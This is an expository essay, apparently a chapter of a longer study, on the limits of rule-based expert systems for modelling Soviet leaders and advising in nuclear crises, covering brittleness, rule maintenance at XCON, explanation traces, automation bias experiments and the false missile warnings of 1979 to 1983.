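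Reviewers who know that a decision came from a computer may judge it more harshly, or be too impressed by it. A blind comparison removes this bias. In a 1979 test of MYCIN, the Stanford medical program, eight specialists rated treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing which came from MYCIN and which from human doctors. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists in the test. Even in medicine, where doctors see how patients respond, the judges rejected many choices made by experts in their own field.

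The RSAC could have done the same with its leaders. Several human teams and several Ivans would face the same 20 situations, and an editor would rewrite all the decisions and reasons in the same style so that the judges couldn't recognize the computer by its wording. The judges would then say which decisions they found plausible and guess which came from a program. Suppose they saw one human and one computer decision for each situation and identified the computer's correctly 14 times out of 20. Judges who were only guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so this result would be only modest evidence of a difference. The test would need more situations, and varied ones, because 20 versions of an invasion of Iran would mostly test the same few rules.

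If the judges couldn't tell the model from a human team, it would be good enough to replace one in some war games. But the human teams would consist of Americans playing Soviet leaders, so an Ivan that imitated them perfectly would also reproduce any misconceptions they had about the Soviet government.

Past and present Soviet officials could have provided a better comparison. In 1990 the advisory board recommended using the new openness in Eastern Europe to interview them about the war scare. The RSAC's situations would have suited such interviews. An interviewer could have described NATO's demonstrative nuclear strike to a former member of the Soviet general staff, asked what the leadership would have discussed, and then shown him what the two Ivans did. The officer could not have been certain, but he might have known who would have been in the room, what they would have been told, and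 whether anyone had a plan for answering one nuclear strike with only one.

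## Finding gaps in the rules and keeping them current

A test shows how a program handles the cases that the tester thought to include. In Norway, earthquakes and mine blasts kept supplying cases that nobody had planned. The people who wrote the Ivans had to imagine every crisis, so any situation they didn't imagine was missing from both the rules and the tests. Expert systems tend to work well on familiar cases but fail suddenly, often without warning, on cases that the rules don't cover. AI researchers call this brittleness.

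### Where brittleness comes from

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, tested the limits of MYCIN, a Stanford program for treating infections, with a hypothetical case. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he imagines a doctor telling the program that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before then because nobody had treated the diarrhoea.

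The link between the bacterium and the drug was sound, but MYCIN's rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, not with illness or death. The program also could not compare one patient's infection with another's, which would have made it hard to modify it to learn from experience.

MYCIN failed differently with bacteria that scientists identified after its builders had finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. If a doctor entered a new bacterium, the program displayed "unrecognized response". That is annoying but fairly safe, since the doctor can see that the program can't help. The cholera advice is more dangerous because it looks just like good advice.

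McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors to run on their own computers. Some would have accepted this if someone kept the program up to date with new tests and drugs. Others thought it was far from usable because it did not indicate its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group was partly repeating a programmers' prejudice that users are idiots. A doctor would presumably know that cholera patients need more than an antibiotic.

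Officials in a nuclear crisis have common sense too, but they lack the doctor's experience of similar cases. The rule for Ivan Q, the invented Soviet leader, is "If American troops are fighting in Iran and Soviet troops hold northern Iran, then seek a ceasefire." This works only if someone in Washington can agree to a ceasefire. If a missile had destroyed the city an hour earlier, both conditions might still be true and the program would still seek one. No specialist would think to tell a knowledge engineer that a ceasefire requires surviving leaders on the other side, because specialists take that for granted.

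In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) saw brittleness as a limitation of large software in general, with expert systems as a clear example. They proposed giving programs the common-sense knowledge that specialists leave out. They also pointed out that working from a detailed specification, the usual engineering practice, had been little help in AI, which deals with ill-structured problems. Without a specification, a builder has no list to check the rules against, so missing rules are hard to notice.

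Another possible remedy is to give the program a theory of its subject, so that it can work out an unfamiliar case from first principles. MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms. Bobrow and colleagues thought programs with such models were still too slow for large practical problems. A program for nuclear decisions would also need a theory of how leaders behave in a nuclear war, and nobody had one that other specialists accepted.

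### Why experts can't cover every situation

The RSAC's first Red Agent described a situation with fifteen variables. If each variable can take three values, such as low, medium and high, there are 3¹⁵, or 14,348,907, possible situations. At one minute per situation, an expert working 2,000 hours a year would need about 120 years to prescribe an action for all of them.

Suppose the experts supply 1,000 cases, or 0.007 per cent of the possible situations. A program that picks the nearest stored case will still answer every time. But each stored case has only 30 neighbours that differ from it in one variable, 420 in two and 3,640 in three. Together, the 1,000 cases and these neighbours make up at most 28.5 per cent of the situations. In more than 70 per cent, the nearest case differs from the actual one in at least four variables. The user can't tell from an order to advance or withdraw whether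 the match was close.

The figure of 14 million exaggerates the problem, because many of the combinations are absurd. For example, a general nuclear war would not leave every alliance intact and every army at its peacetime bases. Even if analysts could dismiss 99 per cent of the combinations, however, more than 143,000 would remain. They might also dismiss the wrong ones, since serious crises often involve events that seemed unlikely beforehand.

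A written rule covers many more situations than a stored case. A rule with three conditions applies whatever the values of the other twelve variables, so it covers 3¹², or 531,441, situations. In principle, 27 such rules could cover every situation. But writing such a rule means assuming that the other twelve variables make no difference. A rule base can therefore give an answer for every situation and still have many gaps, because the people who wrote it never considered most of the situations in which its rules apply.

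A default rule also hides gaps. An analyst might end a table with "otherwise, continue the present plan". Continuing an invasion is a decision, even if the rule sounds cautious, and the screen shows the same advice whether a specialist considered the situation or nobody did.

The program would be better if it displayed how many variables differ between the current situation and the nearest stored case, and gave no answer when more than two did. This would catch many bad matches, but it would miss one where the only difference was whether anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

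### What tables and checks can find

A decision table makes some gaps visible. Suppose an analyst has written three rules for a Soviet leader who is invading West Germany:

- If there is no warning of NATO nuclear use, then continue the offensive.
- If there is clear warning of NATO nuclear use, then put the missile forces on alert.
- If the leader has lost contact with his army, then halt the offensive and change nothing else.

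All three sound sensible. Setting them out as a table shows how they work together:

| Warning of NATO nuclear use | Good contact with the army | Poor contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continue the offensive | Continue the offensive | Conflict: continue or halt |
| Unclear | Empty | Empty | Halt and change nothing else |
| Clear | Alert the missile forces | Alert the missile forces | Conflict: alert the missile forces or change nothing else |

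Only five of the nine cells contain a single answer, and the others are empty or contain conflicting answers. The empty cells are worrying because warning in a real crisis would often be unclear. The conflicts are easy to overlook because RAND-ABEL uses the first row that fits. If the analyst had put the rule about continuing the offensive first, this leader would continue it with an army he couldn't reach, and no error message would appear.

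A single table for fifteen variables with three possible values each would need more than 14 million cells. Davis and colleagues made the problem manageable by grouping variables into a hierarchy, with broad judgements such as "risks" at the top. For example, an analyst could divide fifteen variables into five groups of three. A 27-cell table would reduce each group to one judgement of low, medium or high, and a 243-cell table would combine the five judgements. A small team could fill in and argue about the resulting 378 cells within a few weeks.

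The saving comes with a loss of detail, since each group reduces 27 combinations to three values. If poor communications and a fuel shortage are each tolerable alone but disastrous together, and they belong to different groups, the final table may not be able to represent the danger. A table also cannot reveal a variable that was left out of it, however large the table is.

Formal lists of conflict states help similarly. In the RSAC's escalation matrix, for example, analysts could see from a blank cell that they had postponed a move. Davis and colleagues thought that without a structure like this an analyst could not answer "when would one be done, and how would one know?" But blank cells can't reveal conflicts that are missing from the list. In 1986 they wanted to add more conflicts in the Far East and the Middle East, and to make the rules more sensitive to the pace of events and to failures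 of command. They recognised these weaknesses by thinking about the subject, which no automatic check can replace.

Computers are good at checking consistency. The ideal expert system that Davis took from the textbooks included a "consistency enforcer". A checking program can compare every pair of rules and report those whose conditions can hold together but whose conclusions conflict. It can also find rules that can never apply and conclusions that no other rule uses. With 3,500 rules there are about 6.1 million pairs, which a computer can check but a person can't. An analyst still has to specify which actions are incompatible. Otherwise the program won't flag, for example, a leader who reassures NATO and disperses his bombers in the same hour, even though the second action might undo the first. It also can't detect errors in rules that are consistent with each other.

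In a sensitivity run, the analyst changes an input and sees whether the decision changes. Starting from one situation with fifteen three-valued variables, 30 runs test every change to one variable and another 420 test every change to two. This is a good way to find rules that react too sharply. For example, if Ivan K's decision changes when his nuclear strength in Europe falls from 2.0 to 1.9 times NATO's, the analyst should ask whether any real leader could know the ratio that precisely. An input that never affects anything is also suspicious. But the runs only test inputs already in the program, and they start from situations the analyst selected.

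The RSAC also warned users when a model leader had only general guidance to apply. Such a warning takes little effort to add, and it directly addresses McCarthy's complaint that expert systems give no sign of their limits. It would work for the new bacterium, but it would not have appeared for cholera, because MYCIN had specific advice about cholera bacteria.

An analyst could use a language model to look for gaps in the tables with little effort. The model could write a thousand short crisis scenarios, and the analyst could run those that fit the program's inputs and read the rest for facts that the rules don't cover. The scenarios would probably resemble crises that people have already written about, so finding no gaps would be only weak evidence that the rules are complete. Still, a scenario in which the capital had been destroyed would have exposed the fault in Ivan Q's ceasefire rule.

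### Parnas's argument against rules in missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed battle management software to track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them. David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of software for military aircraft, sat on an official panel that studied the problem. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explains that he objected because he thought nobody would ever have good reason to trust this software, and that he had no general objection to defence work.

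One of the essays is about AI. Parnas had seen outstanding programs that solved problems once thought to require human intelligence, but the best of them used ordinary scientific methods. He considered it dangerous to build programs from experts' rules of thumb. Together with his essay on battle management, his argument runs as follows:

- The rules that people supply turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate".
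- Builders improve the program by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case that the old rules don't handle.
- This usually produces a program that people understand poorly, so they can't predict when it will fail.
- For some tasks in missile defence there are no experts to ask. Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably distinguish warheads from decoys in flight.
- Software becomes reliable through realistic tests and repairs during use. A missile defence could have no realistic test before the war and no repairs during it.

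Experts' rules almost certainly contain faults, because people explain their own judgements poorly. One argument for expert systems is that writing the rules down makes it possible to correct faults that would be out of reach in an expert's head. That argument depends on someone being able to tell which rules are wrong.

Parnas called programming in general "a trial and error craft", although he trusted rule-based programs even less than badly structured conventional ones. Trial and error can work well when there are plenty of trials. The seismologists in Norway, for example, improved their rules by studying hundreds of corrected events, but a missile defence would get its first real trial in a nuclear war.

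The complaint that nobody understands the finished program applies most clearly to rules that have piled up without a plan. The RSAC's tables and hierarchies were meant to prevent this and probably helped. But Parnas explains elsewhere in the essays why even an orderly program can surprise its builders. Engineers can describe many older kinds of machine with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so they can test a few points and have some confidence in the points between. They can't assume this of software, where a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, as when Ivan K's decision changes abruptly at a ratio of 2.0.

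Engineers could make up for the lack of experts on decoys by using physics and statistics to tell decoys from warheads. That might answer this particular objection, but it would mean abandoning rules of thumb, as Parnas recommended.

Some contractors were much more optimistic. Fiala, a software engineer at Rockwell International, used a survey of existing and planned projects to argue that AI was advanced enough for 32 per cent of all space and SDI software. A survey can show that many engineers are trying a technique, but it doesn't address Parnas's point that nobody could find out in advance whether the software would work when it was needed.

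His argument does not apply equally to every use of rules. He listed six features of battle management that made its software untrustworthy, and most of them are weaker or absent when a program only gives advice:

| Feature | Missile defence | Advice in a live crisis | Peacetime analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential facts remain unknown until the day | Yes: targets and decoys | Yes: intentions | Yes, but analysts can try several assumptions |
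| An enemy may disable unpredictable parts of the network | Yes | Possibly | No |
| No realistic test before use | Yes | Yes | Yes, for leaders' decisions |
| Little chance for people to intervene | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Strict deadlines for the computer | Yes | Less strict | No |
| Huge software with many separately changing parts | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Parnas's case is very strong for weapon control, where a faulty rule could waste the defence on decoys before anyone noticed. In peacetime analysis, a colleague has time to question the strange result that a faulty rule produces. A program that helps officials interpret a missile warning is formally an adviser, but if they have ten minutes, it is closer to battle management than to peacetime analysis because they have little time to catch an error.

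Even in peacetime, there is no realistic way to test an Ivan, so Parnas's doubts about experts' rules still apply. Those doubts are a reason to use several Ivans and to treat surprising results as questions to investigate, but not a reason to stop building them.

### What it took to maintain XCON

Parnas observed that people discussing successful expert systems always cited the same one, a program for configuring VAX computers. He had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare". The program began as R1 at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the maker of the VAX, used it under the name XCON. It checked each customer's order for missing or incompatible parts and worked out how to arrange the roughly 90 components of a typical system.

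McDermott (1980), the main designer of the R1 program, was optimistic in *R1* that refining and extending such a program's knowledge would be quite easy, but DEC found it harder. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who took over the program had no background in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later set up a training scheme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

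The program kept growing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, give the last and largest of these counts:

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1980, on delivery to DEC | 750 | Polit |
| About a year later | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

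The dates from 1984 onwards are publication dates, and some of the counts may have been a little old when published. The jump in the last year may also reflect a different way of counting.

Bobrow and colleagues estimated that developing the prototype into the XCON of 1986 took more than 50 person-years. They also sorted about 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. Somewhat less than 40 per cent made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10 per cent made minor ones. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 per cent with new tasks such as laying out cables. So about half of these rules were added to do the original job properly, and the rest because of changes in what DEC sold or wanted.

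DEC also had a sensible procedure for handling errors. Its staff sorted each reported problem into one of five groups: a wrong description of a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order, or a misunderstanding by the person reporting it. For each of the first four, a particular person had to get the right information and fix the system.

XCON was a success by most standards. It configured more than 97 per cent of orders for the VAX-11 series, and Bobrow and colleagues judged the upkeep expensive but well worth it. Yet Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of its rules changed every year and were becoming harder to change. DEC was developing a new language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain. Parnas's phrase is compatible with the favourable verdict, since a program can give good answers and still be exhausting to maintain.

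Changing half of 6,200 rules in a year means about 12 changes every working day. Each change might affect how other rules behave, and a program with about eight times as many rules has far more than eight times as many pairs of rules to consider. There are about 281,000 pairs among 750 rules and 19.2 million among 6,200, or 68 times as many. The rules in most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but whoever changes a rule has to know which others are related to it.

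DEC had advantages that no nuclear project could match. Its own engineers designed the parts, so they could look up the facts about them. Orders arrived constantly, and a factory worker or customer soon noticed if a cable was missing. The savings paid for the maintenance staff. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that without it a system would quickly become obsolete.

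### When the treaty or the country changes

A new treaty can require anything from changing one number in a compliance program to adding new terms and rules. If the parties lower a ceiling on launchers, an analyst edits one figure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, however, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to inspect the other's sites. SALT II's 5 per cent test for a new type of missile could not identify a banned one, so a program would have needed rules about range and a way to record what an inspector had seen or had not been allowed to see.

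The analyst should keep the old rules when commitments change, because a missile test from 1983 still has to be judged by the commitments in force in 1983. Each rule therefore needs a start date, an end date, and a note of the treaty article it came from. Without that note, someone who amends the program ten years later may not know whether a condition reflects the law or a programmer's guess.

The dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991 caused a more basic problem, because the rules were written as if the country would always exist. The first START treaty, signed that July, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. By the end of the year, Soviet long-range weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If a programmer had replaced "the Soviet Union" with "each successor state", the new rule would have passed every consistency check but allowed the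 four countries a combined 6,400.

The Ivans would have become even more outdated. Ivan Q might use nuclear weapons to defend East Germany, which ceased to exist in October 1990. A rule about a country that no longer exists is at least easy to find, but the RAND-ABEL rule that interprets NATO mobilization as warning of a general conventional war in Europe would have kept running. In early 1999 NATO prepared to bomb Yugoslavia. If an analyst had entered those preparations as mobilization, the program would have concluded that a war between the great powers was coming, the same kind of error as in the cholera problem but caused by the passage of time.

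Analysts could partly solve this problem by attaching conditions to individual rules, similar to the bounds on the RSAC's war plans. The rule about mobilization might carry the note "review if the Warsaw Pact dissolves or NATO fights outside its members' territory". If either event occurred, analysts could search for every rule that depended on it. The method takes little work, but it fails when an assumption seems too obvious to record, as the Soviet Union's survival would have seemed to most analysts in 1986.

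Updating an Ivan in 1992 would also have required new expertise. The specialists' knowledge of Soviet doctrine and the Politburo's habits was not a reliable guide to how Boris Yeltsin's government would behave. An analyst could have kept the decision steps, the table format and the combat calculations, but would have had to write a new essay on the leader and rewrite most of the rules that followed from it.

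Errors in a crisis program would also be less likely to be reported than errors in XCON, which people used every day. The program might sit idle for years while its facts went out of date. Regular exercises would help, provided that the scenarios came from current events and that someone had the time and money to correct the rules afterwards. Without such exercises, officials might first discover an outdated rule during a crisis.

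## Explaining advice and preventing overreliance

An official can still reject advice that comes from a faulty or outdated rule, but only if they can see how the program reached the advice and are willing to doubt it. Builders of expert systems worked hard on explanations, but an explanation can look complete while omitting the reason that matters. People also often follow a computer even when they have better evidence.

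### What a rule trace leaves out

Expert systems usually explain their advice with a trace, a list of the rules the program applied and the facts that satisfied them. In MYCIN, the trace began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP code. The team then realized that an English version would give doctors a "partial justification" for the program's questions.

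Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes how incomplete MYCIN's explanations were. When he tried to use its rules to teach medical students, he was surprised by how little the explanations helped. In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Typing "WHY" produces the explanation that the answer will help determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. A second "WHY" produces the explanation that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids. A third produces the rule behind the questions: if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving steroids, there is evidence for three kinds of bacteria, with certainty factors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

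The doctor now knows how the question connects to the diagnosis, but not why steroids make those bacteria a more likely cause. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN could not explain this because nobody had put it in the knowledge base.

The order of the questions could also mislead a student. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. A student could easily think the program had ranked alcoholism as the more likely cause.

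Clancey's best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule leaves out this reason. Someone who doesn't know the reason can't tell when to break the rule, as a doctor might to save a child's life.

Adding reasons to the rules helps less than one might hope. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or gave slow and tentative answers. A satisfying reason can also be false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited this explanation, but the rule still worked. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) had come to see a written justification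 as a record of why someone wrote a rule, which helps other people interpret and improve it, rather than as proof that the rule is correct.

Such a record would be valuable in a nuclear adviser. Under the invented rule discussed earlier, if the other side disperses its bombers but its leaders stay in the capital, the dispersal is a signal rather than preparation for an attack. A trace would show the dispersal, the leaders' location and the conclusion, but not the author's assumption that leaders planning an attack would first leave the capital. If that assumption were recorded with the rule, an official who knew about a new bunker under the capital could see at once that the rule no longer held.

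Paul Davis complained that RAND's English-like code was "transparent line-by-line but opaque as a whole", and a trace that lists 60 rules has the same problem. Suppose one rule treats NATO's mobilization as a warning, another lowers the leader's prospects because NATO has more troops, and a third raises the risks because NATO's members are cooperating. Each rule is reasonable, but an official who checks them one at a time may not notice that all three make the situation look worse because of the same event.

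A more useful explanation would identify which facts, if different, would change the advice. The program could rerun the case with one fact changed at a time and show, for example, that it would recommend waiting if the mobilization were an exercise. The official would then know which report to check first.

### Value judgements inside the rules

The tetracycline rule also contains the value judgement that avoiding black teeth is worth giving up a useful drug. Most people would agree, so nobody notices it. Clancey observed that the certainty factors in many of MYCIN's rules mixed probability with costs and benefits. A factor of 0.4 might mean that an infection was fairly likely, or that it was less likely but too dangerous to leave untreated, and the trace displayed the same number in both cases.

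Gennady Kochetkov and Viktor Sergeev, two Soviet contributors to SIPRI's 1987 book, returned to this problem in an article translated in JPRS's *World Economy & International Relations* (1990). They wrote about conventional weapons that would select and attack targets without human control, not programs that advise people. They called the values built into such a weapon its "valueware" and thought designers were giving it too little attention.

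Part of Kochetkov and Sergeev's argument applies to any program that recommends an action. Designers describe a decision as a rational choice among alternatives according to set criteria. Experts have to supply both the alternatives and the criteria, and their choices reflect the society they live in. Kochetkov and Sergeev gave the example of military specialists who had begun to judge success by the ammunition needed to destroy a target, instead of by whether the enemy had lost the will to fight. Measuring success by ammunition seems technical, but it depends on a view of what the war is for.

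They wanted designers to build moral and legal standards into the weapons but admitted that nobody knew how. Attempts to express values in formal logic had achieved little. The hardest part was ranking the values, because people's rankings change with the situation. A government might normally put secrecy above reassuring its opponent, then reverse the order when the opponent seems about to fire.

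A value judgment can look like a technical setting in an adviser's rules. Suppose one rule is "If the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent, then recommend dispersing the bombers." Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *L* the harm from leaving the bombers on the ground if one comes, and *F* the harm from dispersing them needlessly, which might frighten the other side. Ignoring everything else, dispersal is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. At 5 per cent, the two are equal only if *L* is 19 times *F*. Whoever wrote the rule has therefore decided, perhaps without realizing it, that losing the bombers would be 19 times as bad as alarming the other side for nothing.

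An official who thinks that failing to respond to a real attack would be only four times as bad as responding to a false alarm should use a threshold of 20 per cent, not the program's 5 per cent. If the program estimates the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, the two thresholds lead to opposite recommendations, even though nobody disagrees about the evidence. The program's trace would show only that 10 per cent is above its threshold.

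The difficulty Kochetkov and Sergeev describe is smaller for an advisory program than for a weapon, because a person can still supply the value judgments. The program could report the 10 per cent estimate and prompt officials to enter how much worse one error would be than the other. Officials should make that judgment before a crisis, since under pressure they will probably accept whatever number is already on the screen.

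### Experiments on overreliance

Overreliance, which psychologists usually call automation bias, means accepting a system's advice, or its lack of a warning, when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

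*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both in a simulated flight task. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to give the details of the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that told them when something needed a response and what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

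Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct prompts for 88, was silent for six, and gave wrong instructions for six. The average results were:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

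The students without the aid received no prompts, and their figure for the last six events is derived from the totals. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still improved the overall score, because it helped with ordinary events much more often than it failed. The students gained about 11 correct responses from its help and lost about six to its failures. But if each error caused by those failures had done twice as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without the aid. This matters for expert systems because they are most likely to fail in unusual cases, which may also be the most dangerous ones in a nuclear crisis.

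If people had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have lowered the total score once it failed in more than about a fifth of events. People might trust a worse aid less, but the students' opinions of the aid did not reliably predict their behaviour. They thought its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when they were correct 94 per cent of the time, and still followed most of the wrong ones.

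Professionals make these errors too, not just students playing a simple computer game. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

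Airline pilots have also made both kinds of error in simulators. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" signals that had not been there. An official who follows a program's advice might later sincerely report having seen independent evidence for it that did not exist. Investigators should therefore use a record of what was on the screen as well as interviews.

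Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and could change their answers after receiving a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to overreliance, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Participants' choices also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

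The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study can't show how often a general would make the same mistake. It does suggest that a short introduction to AI could be worse than none if it makes officials confident without teaching them how the system fails.

### Rejecting good advice

A person can also do harm by ignoring a system that is right. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, some of them wrong. They often preferred their own forecasts or another person's, even when they had seen the model do better. People seem to forgive an error more easily when a person makes it than when a computer does.

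Milder distrust is also common. In one set of experiments, people judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. They did worse than they would have by optimally combining the aid's answers with their own.

The most serious military example is probably the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which was not an expert system, correctly showed the aircraft climbing. But officers under great stress reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. The passengers might have survived if the officers had relied on the computer's data.

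Telling officials to be more sceptical of computers in general would therefore be a mistake. They would make fewer errors of commission but leave more good advice unused. Officials need some other source of evidence to know when to doubt the program.

### The false missile warnings

In the nuclear field, the best evidence of how people respond to alarming computer displays comes from missile warning systems, which gave false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983. These systems collected and processed satellite and radar data and sent the results to command posts. They were not expert systems, because they did not apply an expert's rules about what an opponent intended, but officers still had to decide within minutes whether to believe a computer.

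On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, indicated a large Soviet attack. Someone had fed a test tape containing a simulated attack into a computer connected to the live warning system. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that the alert lasted six minutes and that ten fighters took off. Missile crews also went on alert. Because the data imitated a real attack, studying the display more closely would not have exposed the error, and officers had to look at other evidence. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack.

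At 1:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The command called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and a display at the Pentagon began to show submarine-launched missiles. Crews of about 100 B-52 bombers went to their aircraft and started the engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii.

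Senior duty officers at the three command posts discussed the warning by telephone. They doubted it because NORAD's own systems showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur, and it did three days later.

The cause was a single faulty chip in a communications computer. To test the lines, the system constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The chip replaced the zeros with random digits. A standard check for corrupted messages would probably have caught the fault, but the system had none.

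During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at about three in the morning reporting a massive attack. He was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* links the call to the 1979 alarm, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places it in June 1980.

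Borning and most other reviewers concluded that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. Borning credited human judgement, procedures that gave people enough time to notice a computer fault, and the requirement for confirmation by a separate system, such as radar. He could not find out whether Soviet systems had failed in similar ways.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The satellite system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

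Petrov's decision was right, but it rested partly on a rule of thumb that could fail, namely that a real attack would involve many missiles. An attacker might use a few missiles to destroy the enemy's command posts before launching the rest. The absence of missiles on radar was much better evidence, but it came only after real missiles would have been well on their way.

The time for such checks depends on geography. Borning puts the flight of a land-based missile between the United States and the Soviet Union at about 30 minutes. A satellite could report the launch within minutes, and American radars could detect the missile about halfway through its flight, leaving about 15 minutes for a decision. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. If radar again confirmed the launch halfway through the flight, Soviet leaders would have had about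 six minutes.

Even during a brief check, Soviet observers could have seen some of the American preparations and responded with their own alert, which the Americans might have taken as confirmation of the original warning. The Pentagon detected no such response in June 1980. The November 1979 alarm came at a time of low tension, and Borning thought people would be less willing to blame a computer during a serious crisis.

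Repeated false alarms create the opposite danger, that an officer who has seen several may dismiss a real warning. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about handling them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

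During the 1980 alarm, officers became suspicious partly because their screens disagreed. Borning describes a growing interest in "data fusion", the use of computers to merge reports from many sources into one picture. If a program had reconciled the different missile counts before anyone saw them, it would have removed one of the best clues that something was wrong. An expert system for missile warning should therefore display conflicts between its sources, even if the result looks untidy.

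### Safeguards for users

A simple safeguard is to have the official record a judgement before seeing the program's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods with people using AI advice to choose healthier meals. The methods reduced overreliance compared with adding explanations to the advice, but participants liked them less. Officials would probably dislike them too, particularly when they are in a hurry.

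Recording an official's judgement before they see the program's advice also shows when the advice has changed their mind. If their estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 2 to 30 per cent after reading it, a colleague can ask which new fact justified the increase. This takes time, so it suits treaty compliance and crisis planning better than a missile warning with ten minutes left. In an emergency, the official might have time to record only one number and one reason.

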